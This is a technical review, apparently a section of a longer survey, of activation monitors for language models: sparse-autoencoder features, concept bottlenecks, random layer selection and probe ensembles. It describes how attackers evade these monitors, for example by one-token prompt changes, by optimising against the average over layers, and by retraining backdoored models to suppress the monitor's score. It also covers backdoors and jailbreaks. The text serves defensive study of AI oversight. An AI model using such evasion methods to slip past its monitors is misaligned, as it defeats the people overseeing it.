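The list is also easy to change. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the features of three open models by changing or adding a single token in a short prompt. In their main experiment, only 20% to 30% of the most active features remained among the most active after the attack. Attacks meant to switch off one particular feature succeeded about 90% of the time. Even without an attacker, replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap by roughly 30%.

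The attacks had little effect on linear probes that read the full activations. The probes' miss rate on the attacked prompts rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 on prompts with harmful requests. The activations had therefore barely moved in the directions the probes use, and most of the instability came from the sparse list. Part of the reason is probably the list's cut-off, because a small change can drop a feature just above it and add one just below it. The comparison favors the probes, though, because Li and colleagues aimed their attacks at the features. Attacks aimed at the probes might have raised their miss rate much more.

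On this evidence, a supervisor that raises an alarm when a "bomb-making" feature is active would be a poor replacement for a probe. The prompts were only about 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token was a sizeable part of each, and the results might be steadier in longer conversations.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a sparse list between the subject model and a language-model reader. Their *encoder* turns each activation into a few concepts and their *decoder* answers questions from these concepts alone. For every token, the encoder computes

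$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b)$$

The matrix *W*ₑₙ꜀ scores *h* against 32,768 concept directions, and TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero. The second matrix converts the remaining scores into a vector of the original width, 4096, which the system inserts into the decoder. The decoder, a copy of the subject model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) with an adapter, never receives *h* itself. Because the encoder never receives the question, the decoder has to answer any question from the same 16 scores.

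The researchers pretrained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The decoder received the concepts for 16 tokens and had to predict the next 16 tokens. Without a corrective term in the training objective, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in the list. After pretraining, the researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about its user.

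The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can still carry about 196 bits per token, not counting the scores, because there are about 10⁵⁹ possible choices. The concept directions together probably also span all 4,096 dimensions, so no direction is ruled out in advance for an attacker. The argument about the eight fixed directions therefore does not apply here.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could still identify the user's age and gender, two attributes they had kept out of training. Once pretraining reached 36 million tokens, it did so as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the full activations. In another test, they added a direction for one of 58 concepts to the subject model's activations. After enough pretraining, the decoder named the concept as often with the bottleneck as without it, and much more often than the LatentQA reader.

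The bottleneck hurt the decoder's performance on some harder tasks. One test used prompts that had already jailbroken the subject model, and each method was asked what the assistant was thinking about. For one type of jailbreak, the decoder mentioned the dangerous request 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated type, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, even though it had never been trained on unrestricted input. In another test, the subject model was given the answer to a question about large prime numbers. The decoder without a bottleneck was best at revealing that the model had been given the answer, followed closely by the LatentQA reader. The 16-concept version was useful for this only after the full 72 million tokens of pretraining.

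None of these tests attacked the reader. The jailbreaks targeted the subject model, and the added concepts were introduced by plain steering for the decoder to report. The study included no search for text or activations that would make the encoder list the wrong concepts. Its results therefore measure how much the bottleneck reduces usefulness, and provide no evidence that it makes the decoder harder to mislead.

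The bottleneck does let an operator check an answer against the list of active concepts behind it. When the subject model refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half the refusals to legal liability, although the model usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept with a legal description was among the most active. But that description begins with the full stop token, so the concept may be active on much text unrelated to law.

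A second check was more convincing. The decoder attributed some of the model's errors in comparing decimals to thoughts of dates. Date concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier work had fixed such errors by suppressing date-related neurons. Still, a concept's name may not make its relevance obvious. For a prompt implying a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which a reviewer scanning the list could easily miss.

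### Adversarial tests of concept bottlenecks

Researchers have attacked concept bottlenecks in image classifiers directly. Such a classifier first predicts attributes that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then chooses a label from those attributes alone. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) introduced attacks that erase concepts from the prediction or add false ones, found existing models vulnerable, and proposed training on attacked examples as a defence. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) also found that small changes to concept scores could flip a verdict. Other studies, however, found that bottlenecks made classifiers more robust.

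Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, traced part of this disagreement to the kind of attack. They compared a standard classifier with a post-hoc concept bottleneck on the same underlying network, using pictures of birds from an image generator. The bottleneck model was harder to fool than the classifier when the attacker altered the numbers from which the generator produces the whole picture, but easier to fool when the attacker altered the generator's settings for individual concepts. Some of the apparent errors in the second case may be correct answers, because a bird with different markings can be a different species.

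This pattern fits the geometry, since a bottleneck filters out changes unrelated to its concepts but not changes aimed at them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Under random changes to the pictures, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the standard one at every strength tested, but only one of those differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

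The number of concepts made no consistent difference either. On a second set of pictures, Zhang and colleagues flipped concepts at random and counted how often each model changed its label. With 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its label slightly less often than the other model (9.29% against 9.42%), but with 36 it did so more often (3.11% against 2.65%). An operator therefore cannot assume that shortening or lengthening the list makes a supervisor safer.

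### What a narrow reader misses

The supervisor cannot read anything outside the subspace. With *k* = 8, it loses 4,088 of 4,096 dimensions, and training on projected activations cannot recover them. If the subject model comes to represent a dangerous plan in a direction outside the subspace, the supervisor will keep reporting no problem. This is a real risk, since work on SafetyNet, a monitoring system with several detectors, found that information can move out of the subspace that one detector monitors.

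Unrestricted readers also have blind spots, and more input would not have fixed the ones Bersia and Gaintseva found in their oracles. Restricting a reader to a projection of the activations creates a different kind of blind spot, which the operator can state exactly before deployment. An attacker who learns the projection's directions can also state it exactly.

Restricting the input makes open-ended questions the hardest to answer. If the eight directions track deception, violence and six other properties, and an auditor asks which secret word the subject model is hiding, the input does not contain the answer. An oracle will probably give one anyway, and with a narrower input it would have to guess more often. Its training would have to include questions that cannot be answered from the projection, with "not visible" as the correct reply.

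Restricting the input suits a supervisor that has a narrow question to answer. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) argues that reducing dimensions harms general image classification, which needs rich information about an image's contents, but suits a system that only decides whether an input belongs to one known class. By that reasoning, the best candidate for restriction is a language-model supervisor that automatically blocks answers on a few fixed grounds. An auditor looking for problems nobody has named yet needs the full activation, and has time to check a surprising answer.

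Models that continue from another model's cache are the worst candidates for this restriction, because a handful of directions per token would leave them little to continue from. A low-rank correction repairs a received cache by adjusting it along a few directions. It keeps the rest, so it does not narrow what the receiving model reads.

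## Randomising which layers are read

Narrowing a reader's input gives it a fixed blind spot that an attacker can learn. Another defence leaves each activation whole but hides from the attacker which layers the supervisor reads. The operator trains a separate reader for each of many layers. For each request, the system secretly picks a new random set of a few readers and raises an alarm if any reader's score passes its threshold.

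The attacker may know every reader's weights, and the only secret is which readers the supervisor picks at random. The random numbers therefore have to be unpredictable, and nothing the supervisor sends back should reveal its choice.

### What a random draw catches

Suppose there are *n* readers and an attack *escapes* *e* of them, meaning that their scores stay below the threshold. If the supervisor draws *k* different readers, the chance that it misses the attack is

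$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{e}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The first term counts the draws that contain only readers the attack escapes, and the second counts all possible draws. With 32 readers, one for each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chance of a miss is:

| Readers the attack escapes | 1 reader drawn | 4 readers drawn | 8 readers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 32 | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
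| 24 of 32 | 75% | 30% | 7% |
| 28 of 32 | 87.5% | 57% | 30% |
| 31 of 32 | 97% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 32 of 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Drawing four readers at random instead of one cuts the miss rate from 75% to about 30% when an attack escapes 24 of the 32 readers. If the attack escapes 31, four draws still miss it 87.5% of the time, and if it escapes all 32, random selection doesn't help.

The formula applies to one attacked input at a time, so testers need to count how many readers each input escapes. If half of an attacker's inputs escape all 32 readers and the other half escape 16, the average is 24. Applying the formula to that average gives a miss rate of 30% for four draws, but the actual rate is about 53%. Testers can get the separate counts by running all 32 readers once on every attacked input, then use the formula to calculate the miss rate without simulating draws.

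### Trying again

A fixed supervisor gives the same verdict on the same activations every time. With a randomised one, an attacker who fails can send the same request again and hope for a luckier draw. If each try has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of five independent tries gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

The chance stays at 30% if the first alarm ends the attempt, for example because the operator suspends the account. This only works if the attacker can't easily open another account, and it also penalises harmless users who set off false alarms. If each of the four drawn readers flags 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, someone who sends twenty harmless requests has a 55% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

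A milder option is to compute the choice of layers from a secret key and the text of the request, so that identical text always gets the same layers. An attacker could still change the choice by rewording the request, but rewording also changes the activations, so the attacker risks losing whatever let the original evade the supervisor.

### Reading every layer instead

The operator could also run all 32 readers on every request. At the same thresholds, this catches everything that a random draw would catch, plus any attack that only an undrawn reader would flag. It also raises more false alarms. If each reader independently flags 1% of harmless requests, the supervisor flags 1 − 0.99³² of them, or about 27%, compared with 3.9% for four readers.

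This is a weaker argument for drawing a few readers than it looks, because the operator can raise the thresholds. If each of the 32 readers flags only about 0.13% of harmless requests, the share flagged by at least one reader comes back down to 3.9%. Suppose that harmless scores follow a bell curve in every reader, and that an attack escapes 24 readers but still scores on average three standard deviations above normal in the other eight. Four readers drawn at random catch it about 59% of the time at the original thresholds, while all 32 catch it more than 99% of the time at the stricter ones. If the attack scores only one standard deviation above normal in those eight, the figures fall to about 12% and 19%, so reading everything is still better, but neither supervisor is much use.

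The operator can also combine the layers into a single score with a single threshold. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built such a monitor to detect jailbreaks, planted instructions and *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. It measures how much the activation at the last token of the prompt changes from each layer to the next, and how unusual that change is compared with 200 harmless examples. This gives one number per layer, collected in a list *z*. The combined score is

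$$D = \sqrt{(z - \bar{z})^\top P\,(z - \bar{z})}$$

where *z̄* is the average list for harmless examples. The matrix *P* is an inverse covariance matrix, which adjusts for how much each layer's number normally varies and for layers that tend to vary together. Several slightly odd layers can therefore add up to an alarm even if none would raise one alone.

The monitor slowed the models by less than 0.1%, but its false positive rate is a bigger problem. Min and colleagues aimed for 10% and got averages of about 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests. At 12%, the service in the earlier example would flag 120,000 of its million harmless requests.

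Combining scores also removes the guarantee that reading more layers catches at least as much. For one backdoor in a Llama model, the all-layer monitor missed 30% of the inputs containing the trigger. A version that read only one layer near the end missed 0.5%, with almost the same false positive rate. The other layers had presumably diluted the useful layer's signal.

There is little reason to draw layers at random for linear probes, because running probes on every layer takes almost no compute. Randomising makes more sense when each layer takes a lot of compute to read. An activation oracle, for example, has to run a whole language model, either once per layer or on a longer prompt that holds activations from several layers. Moving the activations can also take a lot of bandwidth. In a model with 32 layers of width 4096, at two bytes per number, a 10,000-token transcript produces about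 2.6 GB of activations, while four layers produce 0.33 GB.

If an operator can read only four layers, choosing them at random is safer than always reading the same four, because an attacker who learned the fixed set would need to evade detection only in those layers. Models that continue from another model's cache can't use this defence in the same way, because they normally need the keys and values from every layer.

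A supervisor can also use difficulty, rather than chance, to decide when to run a more compute-intensive probe. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which draft a whole answer at once and refine it over many rounds. A linear probe scores the activations from one layer after each round. If its scores fall close to the threshold in enough rounds, the system passes the request to a larger probe.

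On one model, using the larger probe only for these requests cut the average number of monitor parameters in use by a factor of four to seven. It also scored 0.3 to 2.8 points higher on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, than running the same probe on everything. In one dataset, adversarial prompts made up 64% to 88% of the requests passed on, compared with 47% of the whole dataset, so the rule does select for likely attacks.

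Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid the larger probe by keeping the linear probe confident. The operator could make this trick less reliable, with little extra computation, by also sending a random tenth of the confident cases to the larger probe. The trick would still work nine times out of ten. Liu and colleagues did not test such random checks or an attacker who adapts to the rule for when the larger probe is used.

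### Whether the layers are different enough

The table is useful only if attacks escape some readers and not others. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers hold much of the same information. An attack that hides a plan from the reader at layer 15 may well hide it from the reader at layer 16 too.

How much randomising the layers helps also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker limited to text has to find a single text whose activations evade all the readers, and a change that helps at one layer may make detection more likely at another. An attacker who can edit the recorded activations can alter each layer's copy separately, so more layers mean more work, but evading one reader doesn't make it harder to evade the next.

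Evidence from unadapted attacks suggests that distant layers differ. Min and colleagues measured how well each layer alone detected fourteen backdoors in each of four models, and the best layer ranged from 3 to 45. In Gemma-2, a 42-layer model, the average AUC was 0.52 in the first third of the layers and 0.96 in the last third. Jailbreaks tended to stand out most in early layers and planted instructions in middle ones.

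Min and colleagues call this pattern preliminary, and their detailed results don't all fit it. When they planted ordinary text instructions in programming questions instead of emails, the strongest signals came from late layers in three of the four models.

A monitor that reads a single fixed layer can miss many triggered inputs when the signal is in other layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a monitor that read only the third layer from the end missed 14.2% of triggered inputs on average, and 70% for one backdoor. A monitor that read all layers missed 0.9% on average, with slightly more false alarms. On Gemma-2, where late layers carry most of the signal, the single-layer monitor did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7% for the all-layer monitor.

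Differences between layers don't help a randomised supervisor, however, when some layers are useless for detection. An early layer of Gemma-2 detects backdoors barely better than chance, so a supervisor that drew evenly from all 42 layers would waste about a third of its draws. Suppose 12 of the 32 readers in the earlier example can't detect some behaviour even without an attack. The attacker then has to escape only 12 of the remaining 20 to reach the 24 that give a 30% miss rate. Dropping the weak layers would stop the waste, but the operator would have to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

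*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) made the stronger claim that the layer a probe read largely determined whether it recognised unfamiliar versions of an attack. According to a later note on the paper, errors in the evaluation code leave its experimental results unsupported, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim.

According to the note, one theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments. It is that a defence which checks whether an activation resembles harmless ones at a single layer cannot catch an attack whose activation does resemble them at that layer. This is nearly true by definition, and it applies to each layer separately. The argument does not show how hard it is to resemble harmless activations at many layers at once, and a randomised supervisor depends on that difficulty.

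For activation oracles, the operator may not need a separate reader for each layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their original oracle on activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model, choosing among them at random, so one oracle can read all three. But if the same oracle reads every layer, an attack that exploits how it answers questions might work whichever layer is chosen.

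Reading from a random depth may also reduce accuracy. Bauer and colleagues found that their oracle performed best on layer 22, about 62% of the way through the subject model. Moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised its score on their test suite by 0.025, and giving it layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The original training recipe scored 0.244. The biggest improvement came on tasks about how two versions of a model differ.

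The five-layer result shows that neighbouring layers are worth reading together, but not why. Each layer may add information of its own, or the oracle may make fewer mistakes because it gets several noisy copies of the same information. Only new information would help much against an attacker, and nobody attacked the oracle in these tests. The extra layers also make the oracle's input longer and its training slower, and Bauer and colleagues say that most of the benefit comes from choosing one layer at about 65% depth.

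### Optimising against the average

Keeping the draw secret prevents an attacker from knowing which readers to target, but the attacker can target them all. If every layer is equally likely to be drawn, the average score over all possible draws is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} s_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where *s*ₗ is the score that the reader for layer *ℓ* gives that layer's activation *h*ₗ. Nothing in this average is random. An attacker with gradients can search for an input that lowers it, and doesn't need to know which layers the supervisor will draw later. Security researchers call this approach *expectation over transformation*, and Athalye and his co-authors used it against randomised image defences in 2018. The search may leave one or two readers with high scores, but four random draws will usually miss those.

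Randomness can also make a weak defence look strong in testing. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of ordinary image classifiers and trained it briefly. This obfuscated the classifiers' gradients, but attacks that don't use gradients could still partly break them. When the researchers picked one of three such classifiers at random for each prediction, those attacks stopped working too.

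One of these random ensembles kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, under a popular suite of attacks called AutoAttack. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 18.2%. Some of that remaining accuracy probably came from the underlying classifiers, which had already been trained on adversarial examples. Ensembles without such training had almost no accuracy left under adaptive attack.

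Boytsov and colleagues attribute most of the apparent robustness to the obfuscated gradients, so the drop from 90.8% to 18.2% doesn't measure the effect of randomisation alone. The random choice mattered because it defeated the attacks that would otherwise have exposed the problem. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomised defence, but the warning is easy to miss, and the version recommended for such defences uses only gradient attacks. A tester can also introduce randomness by accident, by leaving a network in training mode so that its units keep switching off at random.

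A literature search found no adaptive test of a language-model supervisor that draws its layers at random. The closest evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who tested their all-layer monitor against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker retrained a backdoored Llama model, trying to keep the monitor's combined score low and the backdoor working. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that got past each monitor, for three backdoors and increasing pressure to evade.

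| Pressure to evade | All-layer monitor | Monitor on one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Low | 0%, 0%, 0% | 27.5%, 0%, 0% |
| Medium | 15.5%, 2%, 0% | 97%, 98.5%, 35% |
| High | 16.5%, 4%, 76.5% | 90%, 97%, 100% |

At medium pressure, the single-layer monitor detected almost none of the inputs for two of the backdoors, while the all-layer monitor still caught most of them. Min and colleagues conclude that suppressing the signal at every depth is fundamentally harder than suppressing it at one. The paper doesn't describe a separate attack on the single layer alone, so that monitor seems to have failed against training aimed at the combined score. The comparison shows how fragile a monitor that reads one fixed layer can be, but it doesn't measure how much harder an attacker has to work when the other layers are monitored too.

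The results give randomisation some support, since an attack can defeat one layer and still be visible across the others. But an attacker can sometimes hide most of the signal, as with the third backdoor at high pressure. This attacker could change the subject model's weights, which is far more access than someone who can only send it text has. Min and colleagues leave adaptive attacks through the input to future work. Working out how well a random draw of layers would have done would also require counting how many individual layers still flagged each input after the retraining.

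## Using several independently trained readers

Reading several layers helps only when one reader catches an attack that another misses. An operator can also get readers that fail differently by training them separately, with different data or designs. The operator then runs this group, called an *ensemble*, on every request and combines the verdicts. How much an ensemble improves on its best member depends on how often its members miss the same attacks.

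### When a second reader helps

Suppose that one reader misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and another misses a share *p*₂. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, with each attack counting as 1 for a reader that misses it and 0 for a reader that catches it. Each *σ* is the standard deviation of one reader's ones and zeros. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged, and *ρσ*₁*σ*₂ is the covariance, the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds *p*₁*p*₂.

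If each reader misses 10% of attacks, both miss the same attack 1% of the time when *ρ* is 0 and 6.4% of the time when *ρ* is 0.6. The second reader therefore catches 90% of what the first one misses if their misses are uncorrelated, but only 36% if the correlation is 0.6. A second reader may still be worth using at that correlation, but an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of more than six.

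Two readers can have a low *ρ* even when the weaker one misses every attack that the better one misses, because *ρ* can reach 1 only when their miss rates are equal. If the better reader misses 10% of attacks and the weaker one misses 50%, this overlap gives a *ρ* of 0.33, the highest value possible at those rates. Testers should therefore report the joint miss rate as well as the correlation.

With three or more readers, knowing every pairwise correlation doesn't determine how many attacks get past all of them. If three readers each miss 10% of attacks and every pair is uncorrelated, the share that all three miss can be from 0 to 1%, compared with 0.1% under full independence. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, mention recent work that makes the same point about groups of language models. The only safe way to find the share is to run every reader on the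 same attacks and count how many they all miss.

### Combining the verdicts

The simplest rule raises an alarm if any reader flags the request. A majority rule raises one only if more than half of the readers do, and an averaging rule compares their mean score with a single threshold. The table compares the first two rules for three readers, each of which misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests.

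| Rule | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed if 6% of attacks fool all three | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any of the three | 0.1% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| At least two of the three | 2.8% | 6.5% | 0.03% |

The column with shared failures keeps each reader's overall miss rate at 10%, which puts the correlation between any two readers at about 0.57. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.

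If the readers' misses are independent, the any-flag rule cuts missed attacks a hundredfold compared with a single reader and triples the false alarms. When 6% of attacks fool all three readers, the any-flag and majority rules miss almost the same share of attacks, but the majority rule raises a hundredth as many false alarms. That makes the majority rule look better against attackers who don't adapt, but an adaptive attacker has to fool only two readers under it, rather than all three under the any-flag rule.

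A majority can also outvote a reader that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen language models on legal questions with fixed answer options. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer. A supervisor can instead act on an alarm from a single dissenting reader, provided that the operator can tolerate the false alarms.

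An average uses more information than a vote, because a strong alarm counts more than a weak one. But averaging also lets an attacker cancel two alarms by pushing the third reader's score far enough down. *Telling FIBS*, which averages probes from six layers, first passes each score through a sigmoid, which limits how much any single probe can contribute.

Averaging many readers brings less than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab work this out for language models that grade text, but the algebra applies to any scores. If *J* readers have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is *ρ*, their mean is as accurate as the mean of this many independent readers:

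$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Ten readers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 1.7. Disagreement between the readers reveals only the errors that differ from one reader to another, so the operator can't rely on it to find errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect these shared errors from the scores alone, without an outside reference such as labelled attacks.

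They also analyse someone who tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best average score, and they give an upper bound on how misleading that score will be on average. Adding readers lowers this bound, but at a correlation of 0.6 even an unlimited number of readers would lower it by only about 23%. The bound holds only while the readers' errors behave as they did in calibration, and an attacker with access to gradients looks for inputs on which they don't.

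A similar sum applies to an attacker with write access who faces *m* linear probes under the any-flag rule. Suppose that every weight vector has length one, that the attacker has to lower every score by the same amount *a*, and that any two weight vectors have cosine *c* (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The shortest change to the activation that lowers all the scores has length

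$$a\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)c}}$$

An attacker has to push about 3.2 times as far against ten probes at right angles as against one probe, but only 1.25 times as far if the ten probes have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. An operator can calculate these cosines before deployment, without running any attacks, to get an early indication of whether the extra probes help.

### Seven safeguards, attacked separately and together

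Operators often stack safeguards because they assume that different mechanisms fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption on seven safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. Two were linear probes, on a middle layer and an early layer. The others were a guard model (a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers), a filter for improbable text, a statistic for detecting odd tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and takes the majority result.

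The main subject model was Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training. An automated attack used knowledge of the safeguard it faced to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three runs with different random seeds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people tend to run together:

- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the correlation between two safeguards when the attacker writes separate prompts for each. It shows whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
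- *Prompt-level co-failure* is the correlation when both safeguards receive the same prompt. The joint miss formula needs this one.
- The *assembled-stack residual* is the share of attacks that succeed when the attacker targets the whole stack at once, which is what an operator actually faces.

At the level of behaviours, the fifteen pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because when the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguard, the two runs correlated at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind it differed from one another by up to 0.094. No pair was therefore distinguishable from the level that the attack reaches by itself.

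Most of the agreement comes from the requests, because some are much easier to get answered than others. Controlling for this removed 71% of the average correlation between those fifteen pairs. The safeguards are still not independent, but an operator can't tell from a raw correlation which two of them share a weakness. A tester needs a no-safeguard baseline to interpret the correlation, and estimating that baseline reliably takes several runs. On Llama-2, a second subject model, the three estimates were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17.

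The prompt-level figures had a different problem. The early-layer probe and the text filter had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 attacked prompts. Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through on nearly all of these prompts. When two readers never raise an alarm, their correlation reflects their thresholds and can't be used to measure their diversity.

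Before the attack, the middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording. It blocked none of the 300 attacked prompts, whose highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had set that threshold to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of harmless prompts from the same benchmark as the harmful ones. The early-layer probe was worse. It had mostly learned to detect topics, since it distinguished two collections of harmless text from each other (AUC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64).

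Running both probes together gave no added protection. Attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time against the pair, 72.7% against the better probe alone, and about 74% with no safeguard. The difference between the pair and the better probe is small enough to be chance.

Larger stacks blocked more attacks, but fewer than separate tests suggested. The researchers left out the guard model, because it blocked nearly everything, and attacked the other six safeguards as one system. Attacks succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone. When tested separately, all six had failed on the same 47.3% of requests, so the stack achieved less than half of the improvement those tests predicted.

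False refusals were also worse than expected. With all seven safeguards running together, 83 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. When the safeguards ran one at a time, only 60 prompts went unanswered under at least one of them. The other 23 came from interactions, because two of the safeguards change what the model generates. Readers that only examine the same activations can't interact this way. Under the any-flag rule, their combined false alarms are exactly the harmless requests that at least one of them flags, so the 83% figure doesn't predict the false-alarm rate for a set of probes.

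The choice of attacker changed which safeguard seemed worth keeping. The guard model let through 3% of the main attack and 19% of a different attack that used about a thirtieth as many attempts. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests.

Only two of the study's seven safeguards read activations, and both were linear probes trained on the same data, so the study is weak evidence about deliberately diversified readers. Its controls are easier to reuse than its numerical results, since any test of several activation readers could include the no-safeguard baseline and the attack on the assembled system.

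### Four detectors that measure different things

*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) reports a more favourable result with SafetyNet, a monitor built to detect backdoors. Its four detectors learn what harmless inputs look like and flag anything unusual. In the main experiments, all four read one layer's attention pattern (a table of how strongly each token draws on the others) rather than the residual stream.

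One detector uses principal components to measure how far the pattern has moved along a few directions. Two are autoencoders, which compress the pattern and raise an alarm if they can't rebuild it well. The last uses Mahalanobis distance, the same kind of calculation that Min and colleagues used to combine layers, and is sensitive to changes in how the entries vary together. The system raises an alarm if any detector does.

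Chaudhary and Barez attacked this monitor by retraining the subject model so that its attention patterns on triggered inputs resembled its ordinary ones. Average accuracy across five open models dropped from 98.9% to 89.8%. Accuracy under attack ranged from 69.1% on Llama-3 to 99.2% on Llama-2. Two existing detectors scored below 10% in the same test.

They explain the result by saying that hiding from one detector exposes the model to another. In one breakdown for Llama-2, the attack cut the standard autoencoder's detection rate from 89% to 37% but raised the Mahalanobis detector's rate from 24% to 66%. An operator would hope for this effect when using readers with different designs.

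The attacks were only partly adaptive, though. The attacker had extensive access and could retrain the subject model, but the main attack assumed no knowledge of the particular detectors. A second attack used full knowledge of the standard autoencoder but didn't target the other three detectors. Neither attack targeted all four at once, so the claim that no scenario defeats every detector holds only for the scenarios in the study. All four detectors read the same table, so an attacker could keep the harmful behaviour by moving the harmful information somewhere else. This weakens Chaudhary and Barez's argument that the attacker would eventually have to remove the information altogether, and so lose the behaviour.

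The reported figures for the combined system also seem inconsistent. The main results put it at 99.2%, but the breakdown for Llama-2 puts it at 78% under what appears to be the same attack. Its AUC is 1.00 in the main results and between 0.66 and 0.78 in the breakdown.

The results also leave out false alarm rates, which matter a lot when a flag from any one detector is enough to flag an input. The threshold in the main test was two standard deviations above the harmless average. If harmless scores followed a bell curve, each detector would flag 2.3% of harmless inputs, and the four together would flag about 9% if their errors were independent. On a harder set of backdoors, the researchers lowered the threshold to half a standard deviation above the average and reached 82% detection. Under the same assumptions, each detector would flag 31% of harmless inputs, and the four together up to about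 77%. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but the 82% detection rate means little without a measured false alarm rate.

A high score for an ensemble can also come from a single member. When the researchers applied the four detectors to activations instead of attention patterns, the system caught every backdoored input in Llama-2, with and without an attack. This was due to the Mahalanobis detector, since each of the others caught less than a quarter of those inputs. Testers can check for this by removing one member at a time and recalculating the score.

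### What makes readers independent

Changing only the random seed probably does the least to make readers independent. Logistic regression with the usual regularisation has a single best solution, so a linear probe trained twice on the same data will have nearly the same weights. Adapters for activation oracles can differ more, but they still share a base model and training data. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work on models that score answers during training, in which ensembles worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning, though all members still shared some failures.

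Readers can also fail together because they read activations from the same place. Readers that differ only in layer share much of their input, for the same reasons that limit the benefit of choosing layers at random. The choice of token also matters. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), typing errors cut detection by probes that read one token position by 12 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, with no attacker involved. Training the probes on text with errors still left a loss of 3.7 points, while adding a short fixed text after the user's and reading the activations there left a loss of 0.6 points. The test deliberately used more typing errors than most people make, but an ensemble whose members all read the last token of the prompt would share this weakness however it was trained.

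For oracles, the training data may matter more than the seed. Each of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles was worst at naming the word hidden by the model whose activations it had trained on. To test whether this weakness was tied to the word or to the subject model, they fine-tuned a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse. Used together, the two would make up for each other's weaknesses. This is the best available evidence that varying the training data can make oracles fail differently.

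It also shows how an ensemble can go wrong. The natural way to audit a suspicious model is to train an oracle on its activations. Suppose an auditor trains two such oracles with different seeds and adds a standard one, trained on the original model before anyone taught it a secret. The first two may well fail in the same way, and a majority vote would then discard the only correct answer. The auditor couldn't rely on confidence to spot the error, because Bersia and Gaintseva found that failing oracles often remained confident in a wrong word. The auditor would do better to read all three answers rather than take a vote.

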